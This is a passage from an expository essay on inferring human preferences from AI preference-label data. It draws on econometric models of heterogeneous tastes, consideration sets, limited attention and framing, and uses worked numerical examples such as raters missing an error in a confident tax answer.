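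One test of EM-DPO used survey answers from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 1,500 simulated training users answering 32 questions each. Compared with ordinary DPO, the best of EM-DPO's separate models for each country predicted choices more accurately for Britain (71.0% against 68.1%) and Pakistan (76.7% against 75.4%), but less accurately for Indonesia (71.5% against 73.2%) and Mexico (74.7% against 75.4%). Britain, which had the fewest users, gained the most.

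### Why a third option helps

Many raters give far fewer than thirty-two labels. Chidambaram and colleagues show that one label per rater can be too few, however many raters there are. Suppose half of a population values answers A, B and C at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half at −2, 0 and 2. The first half chooses A over B with probability 88% and the second half with probability 12%, so the overall split is 50–50. The same is true of every other pair, and the splits stay 50–50 if 2 is replaced with 20 or with 0. One label per rater therefore cannot distinguish a sharply divided population from an indifferent one.

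If each rater picks the best of all three answers, 87% of each half choose their favourite, 12% choose B and 2% choose their least favourite. Overall, A and C get 44% each and B gets 12%, whereas an indifferent population would give each answer a third. The even split between A and B in direct comparisons rules out a shared dislike of B, which could produce the same overall shares but would make A beat B 79% of the time.

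Chidambaram and colleagues draw the general result from a 2012 econometrics theorem by Fox and colleagues. The theorem assumes that each rater's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the answers. Given unlimited raters, researchers can then identify how the weights are distributed in the population by having each rater pick her favourite from three or more options just once. The features must vary enough, a rater's tastes must be independent of the options she sees, and extreme tastes must not be too common.

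Pairs can also work if each rater judges many of them. A reward with 50 features requires at least 50 sufficiently different pairs per rater, and enough labels to estimate the probability of each choice. A realistic reward model may have thousands of features.

The paper's abstract extends the negative result to any finite number of labels per user, but the proof covers only one label per user. Two labels from the same person would be enough to reveal the divided population above, because someone who picked A over B would usually pick B over C too.

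Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming known features. They model the utilities of all answers with a joint normal distribution, which allows for people who like one answer also tending to like another. They prove that for three or more answers, infinitely many combinations of average utilities and correlations produce the same split of preferences on every pair. For example, if all the averages are equal, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations.

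Data on the best of three identify both the averages and the correlations, apart from an arbitrary zero point and scale. Comparing two answers identifies only the average gap between them divided by the spread of that gap. With three answers, the share of people who hold each of the six possible rankings also identifies how two gaps vary together, and overlapping triples extend this to any number of answers. The number of rankings required grows with the square of the number of answers, which is close to the minimum. But the bound also contains 1/γ²⁴, where γ (gamma) is the smallest probability of any ranking. At γ = 0.1, that factor is 10²⁴, so the theorem shows that a finite sample is enough but doesn't help in planning how many rankings to collect.

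Three-way choices identify the distribution of whatever consistently drives raters' decisions. If raters who miss one tax error tend to miss others, the model will estimate a correlated preference for confident answers, just as it would if those raters liked confidence.

### Two labels from the same person

A developer who can't change the questions can still link labels that share a rater. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows how two labels per person help. The two comparisons may be about different prompts. After training on many such pairs of labels, a model can predict how often one person would make the same choice if she saw a comparison twice. This yields an estimate of how much the value gap varies between people, which anonymous labels can't provide:

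variance of the gap ≈ (P(same person picks A twice) − P(A)²) / σ′(average gap)²

Here σ′ is the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve. The paper uses the variance to correct DPO, which otherwise treats everyone as having the average gap.

The method is approximate and can overcorrect when raters are sharply divided. In the worked case, 60 raters have a gap of 2.2 and 40 have a gap of −2.2, so the average is 0.44 and the true variance is about 4.6. The same rater picks the confident answer twice with probability 0.49, and P(A)² is 0.336, so the formula gives a variance of only 2.7, even with the correct average. The average gap alone predicts that 61% of labels favour the confident answer. The correction lowers this to 54%, but the actual figure is 58%. The method should work better when raters differ less.

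If every type of rater labels every comparison, the developer can recover the average preference gap between the two responses exactly by keeping only the unanimous cases. Suppose one type prefers B by 3 and another prefers A by 1. The odds that both choose B rather than both choose A are e³ × e⁻¹ = e², so the log odds are 2, which is twice the average gap of 1. In an experiment with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text, training on unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%.

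This wastes a lot of data, but the paper proves that with more than three types, a direct method such as DPO can recover the average only if its training objective discards every disputed comparison. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores would use all the labels, but would require training and storing more models. Either way, a type that differs only because its raters miss errors counts as much towards the average as a type with different values.

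## Recovering preferences when options or features are overlooked

Economists face a similar problem when they infer preferences from purchases. Someone who renews the same insurance plan every year may like it best or may never have looked at another, and her purchase record is the same either way. Many economists therefore model choice in two steps. A person first forms a consideration set, the options she examines, and then picks her favourite from it. A researcher can see the menu (the options on offer) and the choice, but not the consideration set.

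Applying this idea to preference data is an inference, because the economists discussed here studied consumers and experimental subjects, not people who judge AI answers. The closest counterpart is a rater who reads one answer closely and skims the other. If she skims the second answer too lightly to consider it, her consideration set contains only the first, and she picks the first however good the second is. The tax example fits less well, because the 60 raters in World 1 read both answers but missed an error in one of them, so they overlooked a feature rather than an option. Some models deal with overlooked features, but the larger literature is about overlooked options, and it usually assumes that a person who considers an option sees everything relevant about it.

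One fixed menu of options, like a single comparison, reveals little about attention. Changing the menu or the features of its options provides more information.

### Removing an option

*Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2014) presents the simplest model. Each option has its own fixed probability of entering the consideration set, whatever else is on the menu, and the person picks her favorite option in that set. In the example below, a rater who considers none of the answers skips the question.

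Suppose the tax question has a third answer, C, which is vague. A rater prefers the cautious answer B to the confident, flawed A, and prefers A to C. She considers A with probability 0.9, B with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.5. Over many occasions, her choices would be:

| Menu | A | B | C | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| A and C | 0.90 | – | 0.05 | 0.05 |
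| B and C | – | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A and B | 0.54 | 0.40 | – | 0.06 |

The rater chooses A more often than B, so a standard reward model would rank A first. But removing B raises A's share from 0.54 to 0.90, while removing A leaves B's share at 0.40. In this model, removing an option raises the other's share only if she prefers the removed option, so she prefers B. A's share with B present is 0.54/0.90 = 0.6 of its share without B, which means she overlooks B 60% of the time.

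Manzini and Mariotti prove that choice data uniquely identify both the ranking and the attention probabilities. They also prove that theirs is the only random choice rule in which, for any two options, removing one can change how often the other is chosen but not vice versa, and in which this effect does not depend on the rest of the menu.

The method requires choices from many different menus, which economists rarely observe outside experiments. A developer can collect such choices more easily because a labelling interface can show any combination of answers.

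### A weaker assumption about attention

Fixed, independent attention probabilities are a strong assumption, because a rater who has just read one long answer may be less willing to read another. *A Random Attention Model* (Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues, 2019) assumes much less. Its condition, monotonic attention, is that removing an option outside a given set must not make a person less likely to consider exactly that set. The idea is that sets of options compete for attention, so removing some competitors should not reduce the attention that a remaining set gets.

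This is enough to reveal some preferences. Suppose removing B lowers A's share. Every consideration set without B is at least as likely as before, so the rater cannot be choosing A less often from those sets. The lost choices must come from occasions when she considered both answers and picked A, so she prefers A to B.

In a random-utility model with full attention, removing an option cannot make people less likely to choose any of the others. This does happen in experiments on the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior product makes a similar but better product more popular.

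Cattaneo and colleagues illustrate the model with an online shopper who prefers product c to a, and a to b. Her devices and search engines show her different numbers of results. She chooses a 50% of the time when all three products are available, but only 15% of the time when b is unavailable, because c moves up the list and she notices it. Under the model, this drop correctly implies that she prefers a to b, but it doesn't determine where c ranks. A more specific model of attention, in which each possible consideration set has a fixed weight, also fits her choices perfectly, but it ranks c, her favourite, last. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a model of attention is correct.

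This caution limits what we can infer, since many datasets contain no such drops. In those datasets, we can infer nothing about preferences from monotonic attention alone, because the person might only ever consider the option she chooses.

### A condition for pairs

For menus of two, Cattaneo and colleagues add an assumption that a person considers both options often enough. It uses a number φ (phi) between ½ and 1:

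P(considers both) ≥ (1 − φ)/φ × the larger of P(considers only A) and P(considers only B)

If this holds and A's share is above φ, she prefers A. For example, when φ = 2/3, (1 − φ)/φ is ½, so if A's share is above two-thirds and she considers both answers at least half as often as she considers either one alone, she prefers A.

To see why, suppose she chooses A more than two-thirds of the time but prefers B. She would then choose A only when she considered it alone, so she would consider A alone more than two-thirds of the time. By the condition, she would consider both answers more than one-third of the time. These probabilities add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

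A 60–40 split is below the two-thirds threshold. It would reveal a preference for A only if φ is below 0.6, which means assuming that she considers both answers more than two-thirds as often as either one alone. For a 90–10 split, she only needs to consider both more than one-ninth as often. A developer can use this condition to state how much attention a conclusion requires, but can't tell from the labels whether raters were that attentive.

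For this purpose, "considers" has to mean "understands". A rater in World 1 may read both tax answers carefully without knowing the rule that one of them gets wrong. She would satisfy the condition in its literal sense every time, so her repeated choice of A would count as a preference for A, even though she would choose B if she knew the rule.

The model also assumes a single preference ranking. Cattaneo and colleagues intend the model for one person's repeated choices, or for a group whose members differ in what they notice but share the same preferences. When applied to pooled labels, it therefore assumes that raters' values don't differ. In World 2, where everyone sees the error, a developer who set φ at 0.55 would conclude that all 100 raters prefer A and that the 40 who chose B had overlooked the error.

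### When people want different things

Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018), in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, allowed for differing preferences by adding a default option to every menu. The default took no effort to understand and was worse than the alternatives, so anyone who considered another option would prefer it, whatever her tastes. How often people chose the default therefore depended only on attention.

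The skip option in the earlier table can serve the same purpose if raters skip only when they have considered neither answer. The skip shares for the pairs AB, AC and BC are 0.06, 0.05 and 0.30. If attention to each answer is independent, these shares determine the probabilities that a rater considers A, B and C, which are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, without any information about preferences.

Suppose many raters have those attention probabilities but different values. In the pair AB, 54% of them consider only A and 36% consider both. If a fraction p of raters prefer A, and attention is unrelated to preference, A's share of choices is 0.54 + 0.36p. If 75.6% of raters choose A, then p is 0.6, so only 60% prefer it. A's share is higher than its support because many raters overlook B.

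A "no preference" button would not work as the default, because a careful rater may have good reason to press it. A developer would need a clearly unattractive default, perhaps a skip button that forfeits a small payment. Even this would detect only raters who consider neither answer, not those who read both and misunderstand one.

Aguiar and colleagues ran an experiment in which 2,135 people recruited online made 12,297 choices among gambles. They used every possible menu and three levels of difficulty, varying how hard a task people had to solve to understand the gambles. They could not reject a model in which people have limited attention and differ in their preferences, even when they required the distribution of preferences to be the same at every difficulty level. They rejected the standard random-utility model for the pooled data. That model fitted the easy and hard versions separately,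 but only if the same population was assumed to have different preferences in each. They estimated that limited attention may have led 24% of people to choose suboptimally in the hardest version, 17% in the middle one and 4% in the easiest.

These results support the general approach more than the arithmetic above. Aguiar and colleagues tested Manzini and Mariotti's independent-attention model, extended to allow different preferences, and rejected it at the easy and middle difficulty levels but not at the hardest.

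Attention may also depend on what a person wants. A rater who cares little about accuracy has less reason to check a tax rule, and one who finds the first answer good enough may stop reading. Kashaev and Aguiar (2021), in *A Random Attention and Utility Model*, allow for this dependence. They assume that the distribution of preferences in the population is the same for every menu (stability) and that monotonic attention holds among people with the same preferences. They prove that data can contradict the two assumptions together, but not either one alone.

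Stability is plausible when a developer assigns menus at random, but it would fail if raters could choose their own questions and tax experts picked the longer menus. Even when both assumptions hold, the data generally narrow down the distribution of preferences without fully determining it.

Knowing the order in which people read the options helps recover their preferences. *Attention Overload* (Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) models people who work down a list and may stop at any point. With enough variation in menus, and some conditions on how far people read, the model identifies the preferences of a mixed population. The paper tests it on an existing experiment about ways to travel, in which people also reported their own rankings. For all six pairs of options, the estimated share preferring one to the other was statistically indistinguishable from the reported share. The estimates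 did not use those reports, so the comparison is a useful outside check, though people's rankings of familiar ways to travel are probably more settled than their rankings of tax answers.

### Changing a feature

A developer can also keep the menu fixed and change the options themselves. *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) shows how this can separate attention from preference. In the simplest case, consumers choose between two insurance plans. Each consumer always considers her current plan, the default, but considers the other only with some probability. That probability rises with the default's price, because people look around when renewing is expensive.

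If everyone considered both plans, only the difference in price would matter. Raising the default's price by one unit would then move as many people to the rival as raising the rival's price would move to the default. Limited attention can break this symmetry. The rival's overall share is

rival's share = attention × attentive share

where attention is the probability of considering both plans and the attentive share is the proportion of those people who choose the rival. A higher default price affects both factors, while a higher rival price affects only the second. By the product rule,

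rival's gain when the default's price rises = attention × attentive response + attention slope × attentive share

default's gain when the rival's price rises = attention × attentive response

The attentive response is how much shares change among people who consider both plans, and it is the same in both lines. The attention slope is how much attention rises with the default's price.

Suppose attention is 0.5, the attentive share is 0.6, the attention slope is 0.05 and both attentive responses are 0.1. The first gain is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.08, and the second is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The difference, 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03, comes entirely from people who start paying attention. Dividing it by the rival's overall share of 0.3 gives 0.1, so attention grows by 10% of its current level for each unit increase in price.

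This does not reveal the level of attention. Attention of 0.8 with a slope of 0.08, an attentive share of 0.375 and attentive responses of 0.0625 would produce the same observations. One way to find the level is to assume that everyone pays attention once the default is expensive enough, and add up the proportional increases in attention as the price rises to that point. If they total 0.69, current attention is e^−0.69, or about 0.5. The other way is to assume that attention follows a logistic curve, which requires observations at only two default prices.

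For raters, the default might be the answer on the left, and obvious typos might replace price. If raters read both answers, adding a typo to either one should move the same number of raters to the other. If some raters read the right-hand answer only when the left-hand one annoys them, typos on the left will have the larger effect. This comparison assumes that raters penalize typos equally in both answers. If they forgive typos in a friendly answer but not in a formal one, the effects will differ even when everyone reads both.

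People can be inattentive even when the two responses are equal. In the example, both responses are 0.05 when the attention slope is zero, although half the consumers never look at the rival. Similarly, raters who always miss the tax error, however the answers are worded, would produce no asymmetry for this method to detect.

### Evidence from shops, hotels and insurance

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested a version of the model for larger menus, in which the probability of considering a product depends on its own price. They had 149 Yale students make 7,450 choices from subsets of ten bookstore products at random prices. The computer selected the subsets and showed expensive products more often. The researchers then tried to recover the process from the choices alone, ignoring the record of which products each student had seen.

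| | Benchmark | Consideration-set model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of price on attention | 0.15 | 0.137 | Assumes full attention |
| Effect of price on utility | −0.173 | −0.196 | −0.054 |

The attention benchmark is the value the researchers set, and the utility benchmark is an estimate based on the record of what students saw. The standard model underestimates the dislike of high prices, at less than a third of its true size, because it treats the frequent appearance of expensive products as willingness to pay. The consideration-set model comes close to both benchmarks, but its estimates for single products are rougher. A second estimation method put one product's basic level of attention at −0.93 (standard error 0.35), when the true value was 0.

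This is good evidence that the method can recover real preferences when its model of attention is right, but it doesn't test whether people's attention follows that model, because the researchers generated the menus from the same formula they later fitted.

An earlier working paper with the same title, Abaluck and Adams (2017), applied the method to Expedia hotel searches in which the site had randomized the order of results. The estimates implied that a hotel's position affected attention but not how much people valued the hotel. A model fitted to hotels in positions 3 to 10 also predicted which hotels would gain most from moving to the top two positions. These findings come from the working paper only, as the published article has no Expedia section.

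Both versions cover Medicare Part D, the American prescription drug insurance programme for older people. More than 90% of returning members keep their plan. Moving them automatically to a cheaper one could help if they stay because they haven't looked, but it does little good if they stay because switching is troublesome. The working paper estimated the cost of switching at $1,000–$1,400 assuming full attention, but only $0–$300 after allowing for inattention. In the published analysis, moving everyone to cheaper plans brought negligible benefits on average, while moving only people who would save at least $300 brought large ones. Nobody recorded which plans these people had considered, so the Medicare results depend on the model in a way the laboratory results do not.

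### Overlooked features

The tax error is more like missing a hidden product detail, such as a shipping time that appears only after a click. Abaluck, Compiani and Zhang (2025) study this case in *A Method to Estimate Discrete Choice Models*, and their method works with as few as two options. In their model, shoppers see some features of every product immediately but have to search to discover another. The main assumption is that shoppers check the most promising products first, so anyone who checks one product also checks every product that looked better at first sight.

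Shoppers who check the product with the best hidden feature always end up with the product they would choose with full information. If another product is better overall, its advantage must lie in what they could already see, so it looked more promising and they checked it too. Only these shoppers respond when the hidden feature changes on the product where it is best, so a researcher can isolate their preferences by measuring how that response varies with other features. The calculation uses a ratio of second derivatives of the choice probabilities. The usual ratio of first derivatives tends to make people look indifferent to a feature they haven't seen.

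In an experiment with e-books that had hidden discounts, Abaluck and colleagues successfully predicted how people would respond on average once they could see the discounts. In Expedia data, their method correctly identified location as the hidden feature, since it was the only attribute the search results did not immediately show.

A developer could treat the severity of a factual error as the hidden feature and length or tone as the visible ones. Two of the method's assumptions would then cause trouble. It assumes that searching fully reveals the hidden feature, but a rater can study a tax answer for ten minutes and still miss an error because she has never heard of the relevant rule. It also assumes that people value the features alike, apart from differences the researcher can observe. An extension allows unobserved differences in how strongly people care about the hidden feature, provided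 they all like it or all dislike it. That may be reasonable for accuracy, which few raters would count against an answer, but it is less reasonable for caution, which some raters want and others find irritating. The method also needs a lot of data, because it relies on second derivatives, which are hard to estimate.

### What limited variation leaves open

*Exogenous Consideration and Extended Random Utility* (Allen, 2024) shows how much depends on such assumptions. In Allen's model, attention may be related to tastes in any way, but it doesn't respond to the features the researcher varies. If those features vary only within limits, every pattern of choices that fits limited attention also fits full attention. This result resembles Patel's equivalence between differing tastes and differing attention, but covers any number of options.

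A rater who never considers an option makes the same choice as one who dislikes it too much for any available improvement to matter. Suppose a developer makes answer A as attractive as possible and 80% of raters then choose it. The other 20% may have disliked it anyway or may never have read it. In Allen's model, the probability that raters consider A can therefore be anywhere from 0.8 to 1. The developer could determine it exactly only by improving A without limit, which is impossible for a tax answer.

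A developer who only wants to know whether shorter answers win more votes can ignore this ambiguity, because both explanations predict the same changes in choices when features vary within the range already tested. The ambiguity matters when the developer wants to know what would happen if raters considered everything. Drawing their attention to A has no benefit under the full-attention model, but under the limited-attention model the benefit could be zero or any positive amount, whatever the observed shares.

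This result does not apply to Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's model because attention in it changes with the features, and the unobserved causes of attention are unrelated to people's tastes. Allen lists that independence as one way to avoid the result, along with changes to the menu and features that affect only attention.

### Features that affect only one thing

Without other assumptions, recovering both attention and preferences usually takes two exclusion restrictions: one feature that affects only attention and another that affects only value.

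Varying the order of two answers can help estimate how many raters overlook one of them. Suppose raters choose A 70% of the time when it comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. Assume that some raters read only the first answer and pick it, the rest read both, and order makes no other difference. The 20-point gap then means that 20% of raters read only the first answer. Among the other 80%, 62.5% (50/80) choose A. Without the assumption that order makes no other difference, the gap could equally mean that A seems better when it comes first.

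Economists often dispute these assumptions. Some studies assume that advertising tells people a product exists without making it more attractive, which Abaluck and Adams-Prassl doubt. They also object to the assumption that price has no effect on attention, because people should search harder when they have more to gain. Similar judgements for preference data might look like this:

| Change | Plausible restriction | How it could fail |
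|---|---|---|
| Random order of the answers | Affects attention only | The first answer sets a standard for judging the second |
| Random bonus for careful work | Affects attention only | Raters choose what they think will earn the bonus |
| A correction in the last paragraph | Affects value only, for raters deciding whether to read that far | Raters look at the ending first |
| Highlighting a passage | Affects attention only | Highlighting suggests that the passage is important |
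| Adding length | None | Length affects both reading and enjoyment |

Random assignment makes the first two rows more credible because it keeps different kinds of raters or answers from ending up in different conditions, but it can't guarantee that the change works through attention alone.

*Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle, 2019) uses a restriction of the second kind and allows attention to depend on preferences. It studies households choosing insurance deductibles, the part of a loss that the customer pays. Prices vary between households, and the paper assumes that this variation is unrelated to their taste for risk. It also assumes a single-crossing condition, meaning that as risk aversion increases, the preference between any two policies switches at most once, towards the safer one.

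In one version of the model, people who were indifferent to risk considered each of the safer policies 15% less often than extremely risk-averse people. If raters behave similarly, those who care least about accuracy will check the fewest facts. Many of them would still choose the confident tax answer after seeing its error, so their labels already match their values. The share of raters who missed the error would then be larger than the share whose labels result from a misunderstanding.

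Single crossing might hold for a set of tax answers that differ only in how far they trade accuracy for decisiveness. It is unlikely to hold for ordinary chatbot answers, which also differ in warmth, length and format. According to Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, a related paper by Barseghyan, Coughlin, Molinari and Teitelbaum places no restrictions on how consideration sets form. Without those restrictions, preferences are only partially identified, meaning that the data give a range of possible preferences instead of one answer.

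### Why pairs are not enough

Most preference datasets contain only pairs, so they lack the main evidence these models use. Under monotonic attention, researchers can infer a preference when removing one option lowers another's share of choices. Removing an answer from a pair leaves only one, and a rater who must choose will always pick it. Its share can't fall, so this test can't identify a preference from pairs.

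Kashaev and Aguiar's assumptions also place no restrictions on choices between two answers. Any split among raters on any pair is consistent with any distribution of preferences, because each rater may have considered only the answer she chose. Their example of data that violate the assumptions requires menus of three options.

Having fewer options also makes it harder to test a model estimated from feature changes. In Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's most general model, each pair of options provides one asymmetry, and each option has one unknown attention slope. Ten options give 45 asymmetries for 10 unknowns, which leaves 35 to test the model. Four options give 6 asymmetries for 4 unknowns, and three give 3 for 3. Two options give only 1 asymmetry for 2 unknowns, so the developer has to assume that one slope is zero to estimate the other, and has no asymmetries left to test that assumption.

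A developer could therefore show some raters three or four answers and others a random subset of the same answers. PRISM's opening prompts had four answers each, but there were no smaller menus for comparison. Larger menus also take more reading. *Attention Overload* cites eye-tracking research in which people looked at more options in total as the menu grew, but were less likely to look at any particular one. Adding a fourth answer to measure attention may therefore reduce the attention raters give to the other three.

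## Changing what raters know and watching who switches

A more direct test keeps the same two answers and changes what raters know about them. The developer randomly splits raters into two groups. One group compares the two tax answers, and the other compares them with a short note explaining that answer A recommends a deduction the law doesn't allow and that claiming it could lead to a bill for the unpaid tax plus a penalty. Because the split is random, the groups should be alike in values and prior knowledge, so any difference in their choices beyond sampling error must come from the note.

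| | A's share without the note | A's share with the note |
|---|---|---|
| World 1: 60 always miss the error | 60% | 0% |
| World 2: 60 see the error and accept it | 60% | 60% |
| Mixture: 35 miss the error, 25 see it and accept it | 60% | 25% |

The note distinguishes World 1 from World 2, which repeated questions could not do. It also identifies the case where every rater values accuracy but misses the error at random 60% of the time. With repeated questions alone, that case looks like World 3, but A's share falls to zero when raters see the note.

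With 100 raters in each group, the 35-point drop in the mixture has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the developer would almost certainly detect it. But the developer would need about 1,500 raters per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller drop, from 60% to 55%.

The two shares show only the net change. A 35-point drop could mean that 35 raters in 100 would switch to B, or that 45 would switch to B and 10 to A. The developer must either show each rater both versions or make an assumption about who switches.

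### What a second frame identifies

Economists call this kind of change in presentation a frame. It can alter attention or understanding without changing the options. When preferences and consideration sets both vary at random, researchers cannot recover the probabilities of either from choice shares in one frame. With shares from two suitable frames, they can recover the probability of each consideration set and identify preferences as well as they could from the same data if everyone paid full attention.

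A simple case shows why the second frame helps. Suppose every rater reads answer A, a fraction b also reads B, and a fraction p prefers A. If reading habits are unrelated to preferences, then

A's share = 1 − b(1 − p)

A share of 76% fits b = 1 with p = 0.76, but it also fits b = 0.6 with p = 0.6. Suppose the developer changes the interface so that everyone has to read both answers, and A's share falls to 60%. In the new frame b is 1, so p must be 0.6. Putting that value into the equation for the original frame gives b = 0.24/0.4 = 0.6.

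This calculation assumes that the new interface does not change preferences. The experiment with gambles at three levels of difficulty relied on the same assumption, because the harder descriptions made a gamble more difficult to understand but did not change its payoffs. In the published version, *Random Utility and Limited Consideration*, Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2023) could not reject the logit attention model, which gives each possible consideration set a fixed weight.

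### Bounds from two imperfect frames

Often neither frame guarantees that raters understand everything. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows what a researcher can still learn about a choice between two options, even if each person chooses only once.

Suppose a developer randomizes the order of answers X and Y. When Y comes second, 40% of raters choose it, and when it comes first, 70% do. If the first position can only attract raters, the 40% who chose Y in second place would also have chosen it in first place. Similarly, 30% chose X even though Y came first, and they would have chosen X in either order. Because order was random, both figures apply to the whole population:

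- 40% would choose Y in either order, and 30% would choose X in either order, so 70% are consistent.
- Of the consistent raters, 40/70, or 57%, prefer Y.
- The remaining 30% take whichever answer comes first, so their choices don't reveal what they prefer.

The share of the population that prefers Y is 40% if everyone in that last group prefers X, and 70% if everyone in it prefers Y. The share is therefore partially identified, with these two values as its bounds.

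The argument rests on four assumptions:

| Assumption | Meaning here | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Frame separability | Order doesn't change which answer a rater prefers | The developer varies something raters care about, such as length |
| Frame exogeneity | The order a rater gets is unrelated to what she would choose | Specialists mostly see Y first |
| Consistency principle | A rater who would choose the same answer in both orders prefers it | She misses the same error in both orders |
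| Frame monotonicity | Moving Y to first place never makes a rater abandon it | Some raters favour the answer they read last |

Random assignment ensures exogeneity. Monotonicity is harder to guarantee, and the bounds depend heavily on it. Suppose a fraction d of raters always choose the answer in second place. They choose Y when Y comes second and X when Y comes first, so they look like consistent raters in both groups. Only 40% − d of raters then choose Y in either order, and only 30% − d choose X in either order. Since d could be as high as 30%, Y's support in the population could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. Among consistent raters, the share preferring Y would be at least 57%, because the contrary raters add equally to the apparent support for each answer and pull the estimate towards 50%.

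Without monotonicity, majorities for the same answer in both positions don't show that most raters support it. If 60% choose Y when it appears second and 70% choose it when it appears first, the lower bound on its support is only 30%.

### Raters whom the frame sways

A developer who wants one figure for the whole population has to make an assumption about the raters who follow the frame. The simplest is that they have the same mix of preferences as the consistent raters, which would put support for Y at 57%. But raters who care strongly about the choice have more reason to read carefully. If those who prefer X care more than those who prefer Y, they will be overrepresented among consistent raters, and 57% will be too low.

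Goldin and Reck found a difference of this kind in data on workplace pensions, where the frame was whether employees joined by default. A sizable majority of consistent employees wanted to join, and those swayed by the default were even more likely to want to.

One remedy is to compare similar raters. Suppose half the raters have bookkeeping experience. Among them, Y's share rises from 36% when it is placed second to 46% when it is placed first, so 90% are consistent, and 40% of those prefer Y. Among the other raters, Y's share rises from 44% to 94%, so only 50% are consistent, and 88% of those prefer Y. If we apply each group's preference rate to all its members, the overall share preferring Y is 64%. This assumes that, within each group, whether raters are swayed by the order is unrelated to which response they prefer.

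Another remedy is to change how easily the frame sways people. Goldin and Reck call such a change a decision quality instrument, and suggest time pressure or having people memorize a ten-digit number. A developer could give some raters more time. If 45% of them choose Y when it appears second and 60% when it appears first, then 45% consistently choose Y and 40% consistently choose X, compared with 40% and 30% before. The extra time has made another 15% of raters consistent, and a third of those prefer Y. The bounds on the share of raters who prefer Y also narrow to 45–60%. This assumes that the extra time doesn't change which answer anyone prefers or make a consistent rater inconsistent.

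None of these refinements corrects a mistake that raters make in both frames. The 60 raters in World 1 choose the confident tax answer whether it comes first or second, so the method counts them as preferring it. Goldin and Reck give a similar example, in which people choose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. Randomizing the default shows who accepts whatever the default is, but everyone else may still be too impatient by their own long-term standards.

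The frame therefore has to act on the misunderstanding itself, as the note about the tax error does. In the mixture, 25% of raters choose A even with the note, and 40% choose B even without it. If the note never pushes anyone towards A, support for A lies between 25% and 60%. To conclude that support is 25%, the developer must also assume that raters choose what they really prefer once they have read the note.

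### What light bulb buyers did after a lesson

Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, made this further assumption in an experiment with 1,533 Americans. Compact fluorescent bulbs use about a quarter of the electricity of traditional incandescent ones and last much longer, but many people didn't buy them. Some may have disliked the bulbs, and others may not have known or thought about the savings.

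Each participant had $10 to spend and chose between one fluorescent bulb and a pack of four incandescents. Most made 15 choices at different prices, read two information screens, and then made the 15 choices again. The researchers carried out one of the choices. For a randomly chosen 70% of participants, one screen explained that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with a fluorescent bulb. The others read about the number of bulbs in American buildings and trends in sales.

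When the two packs cost the same, about 77% of people who had learned about the savings chose the fluorescent bulb, 12 percentage points more than in the control group. The information raised the amount people would pay for the fluorescent bulb relative to the incandescents by an average of $2.30. But 23% chose incandescents even after learning about the $40 difference, which is good evidence that many buyers had other reasons for preferring them.

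Allcott and Taubinsky use choices made after the lesson as a proxy for fully informed choices. This assumes the lesson is what they call a "pure nudge", meaning that it informs everyone who needed it, draws full attention to energy costs and has no other effect. They describe this assumption as perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach.

The lesson probably didn't inform everyone. It ended with a question about the $40 saving, which 64% answered correctly at first. This rose to 89%, but only after those who had failed twice were given the answer to type in. In a later survey, only about 30% gave a figure for the electricity savings that matched the lesson, although some of the others may have misread the question. The effect on what people would pay was 34% larger in the group whose figure matched. A developer who adds a note to the tax answers should likewise expect some raters to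 skim it, and would then mistake their misunderstandings for values.

Researchers need to see each rater's choice before and after receiving information because switches in opposite directions can cancel out. Allcott and Taubinsky show mathematically that information can leave every product's market share unchanged even when many people had been making large mistakes. Suppose 100 raters split 60–40 between A and B. If 20 then switch from A to B and 20 from B to A, the split stays at 60–40, although 40% of the original labels were wrong.

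Asking twice can bias the second answer, since people may stick with their first choice to appear consistent. The researchers therefore gave some participants the information before they had made any choice. These participants' demand for fluorescent bulbs was almost the same as that of informed participants who had chosen before, so there was little sign of this bias.

But in a second experiment, in the stores of a home improvement chain, telling shoppers about energy costs had no statistically significant effect on what they bought, and the researchers could rule out an increase of more than about 5 points with 90% confidence. They suggest that shoppers in the control group may already have had some of the information, or that a busy store weakened the message. Similarly, a note that changes raters' choices in a careful study may have less effect in an ordinary labelling session, where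 raters are working through a long queue.

### Informing a rater or persuading her

The main objection to this kind of test is that an explanation may persuade raters as well as inform them. In World 2, 60 raters knew about the tax error and accepted it. Suppose 20 of them switch to B after reading the note. They may assume that the developer wants them to penalize the error, or the note may make accuracy seem more important to them than it otherwise would. A's share falls to 40%, and the developer wrongly counts the 20 switches as misunderstandings.

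Neutral wording reduces this risk. The note can give the rule and the likely cost without calling the mistake "serious". A sales tax experiment that Patel describes came close to this by giving shoppers a price without an argument. Chetty, Looney and Kroft put the tax-inclusive price on the label in a store that otherwise added tax at the register, and demand fell significantly. According to Allcott and Taubinsky, that study's surveys suggest that shoppers already knew about the tax and the label reminded them of it. But a reminder can also make a fact too prominent, and choices alone don't show how much attention a tax error deserves.

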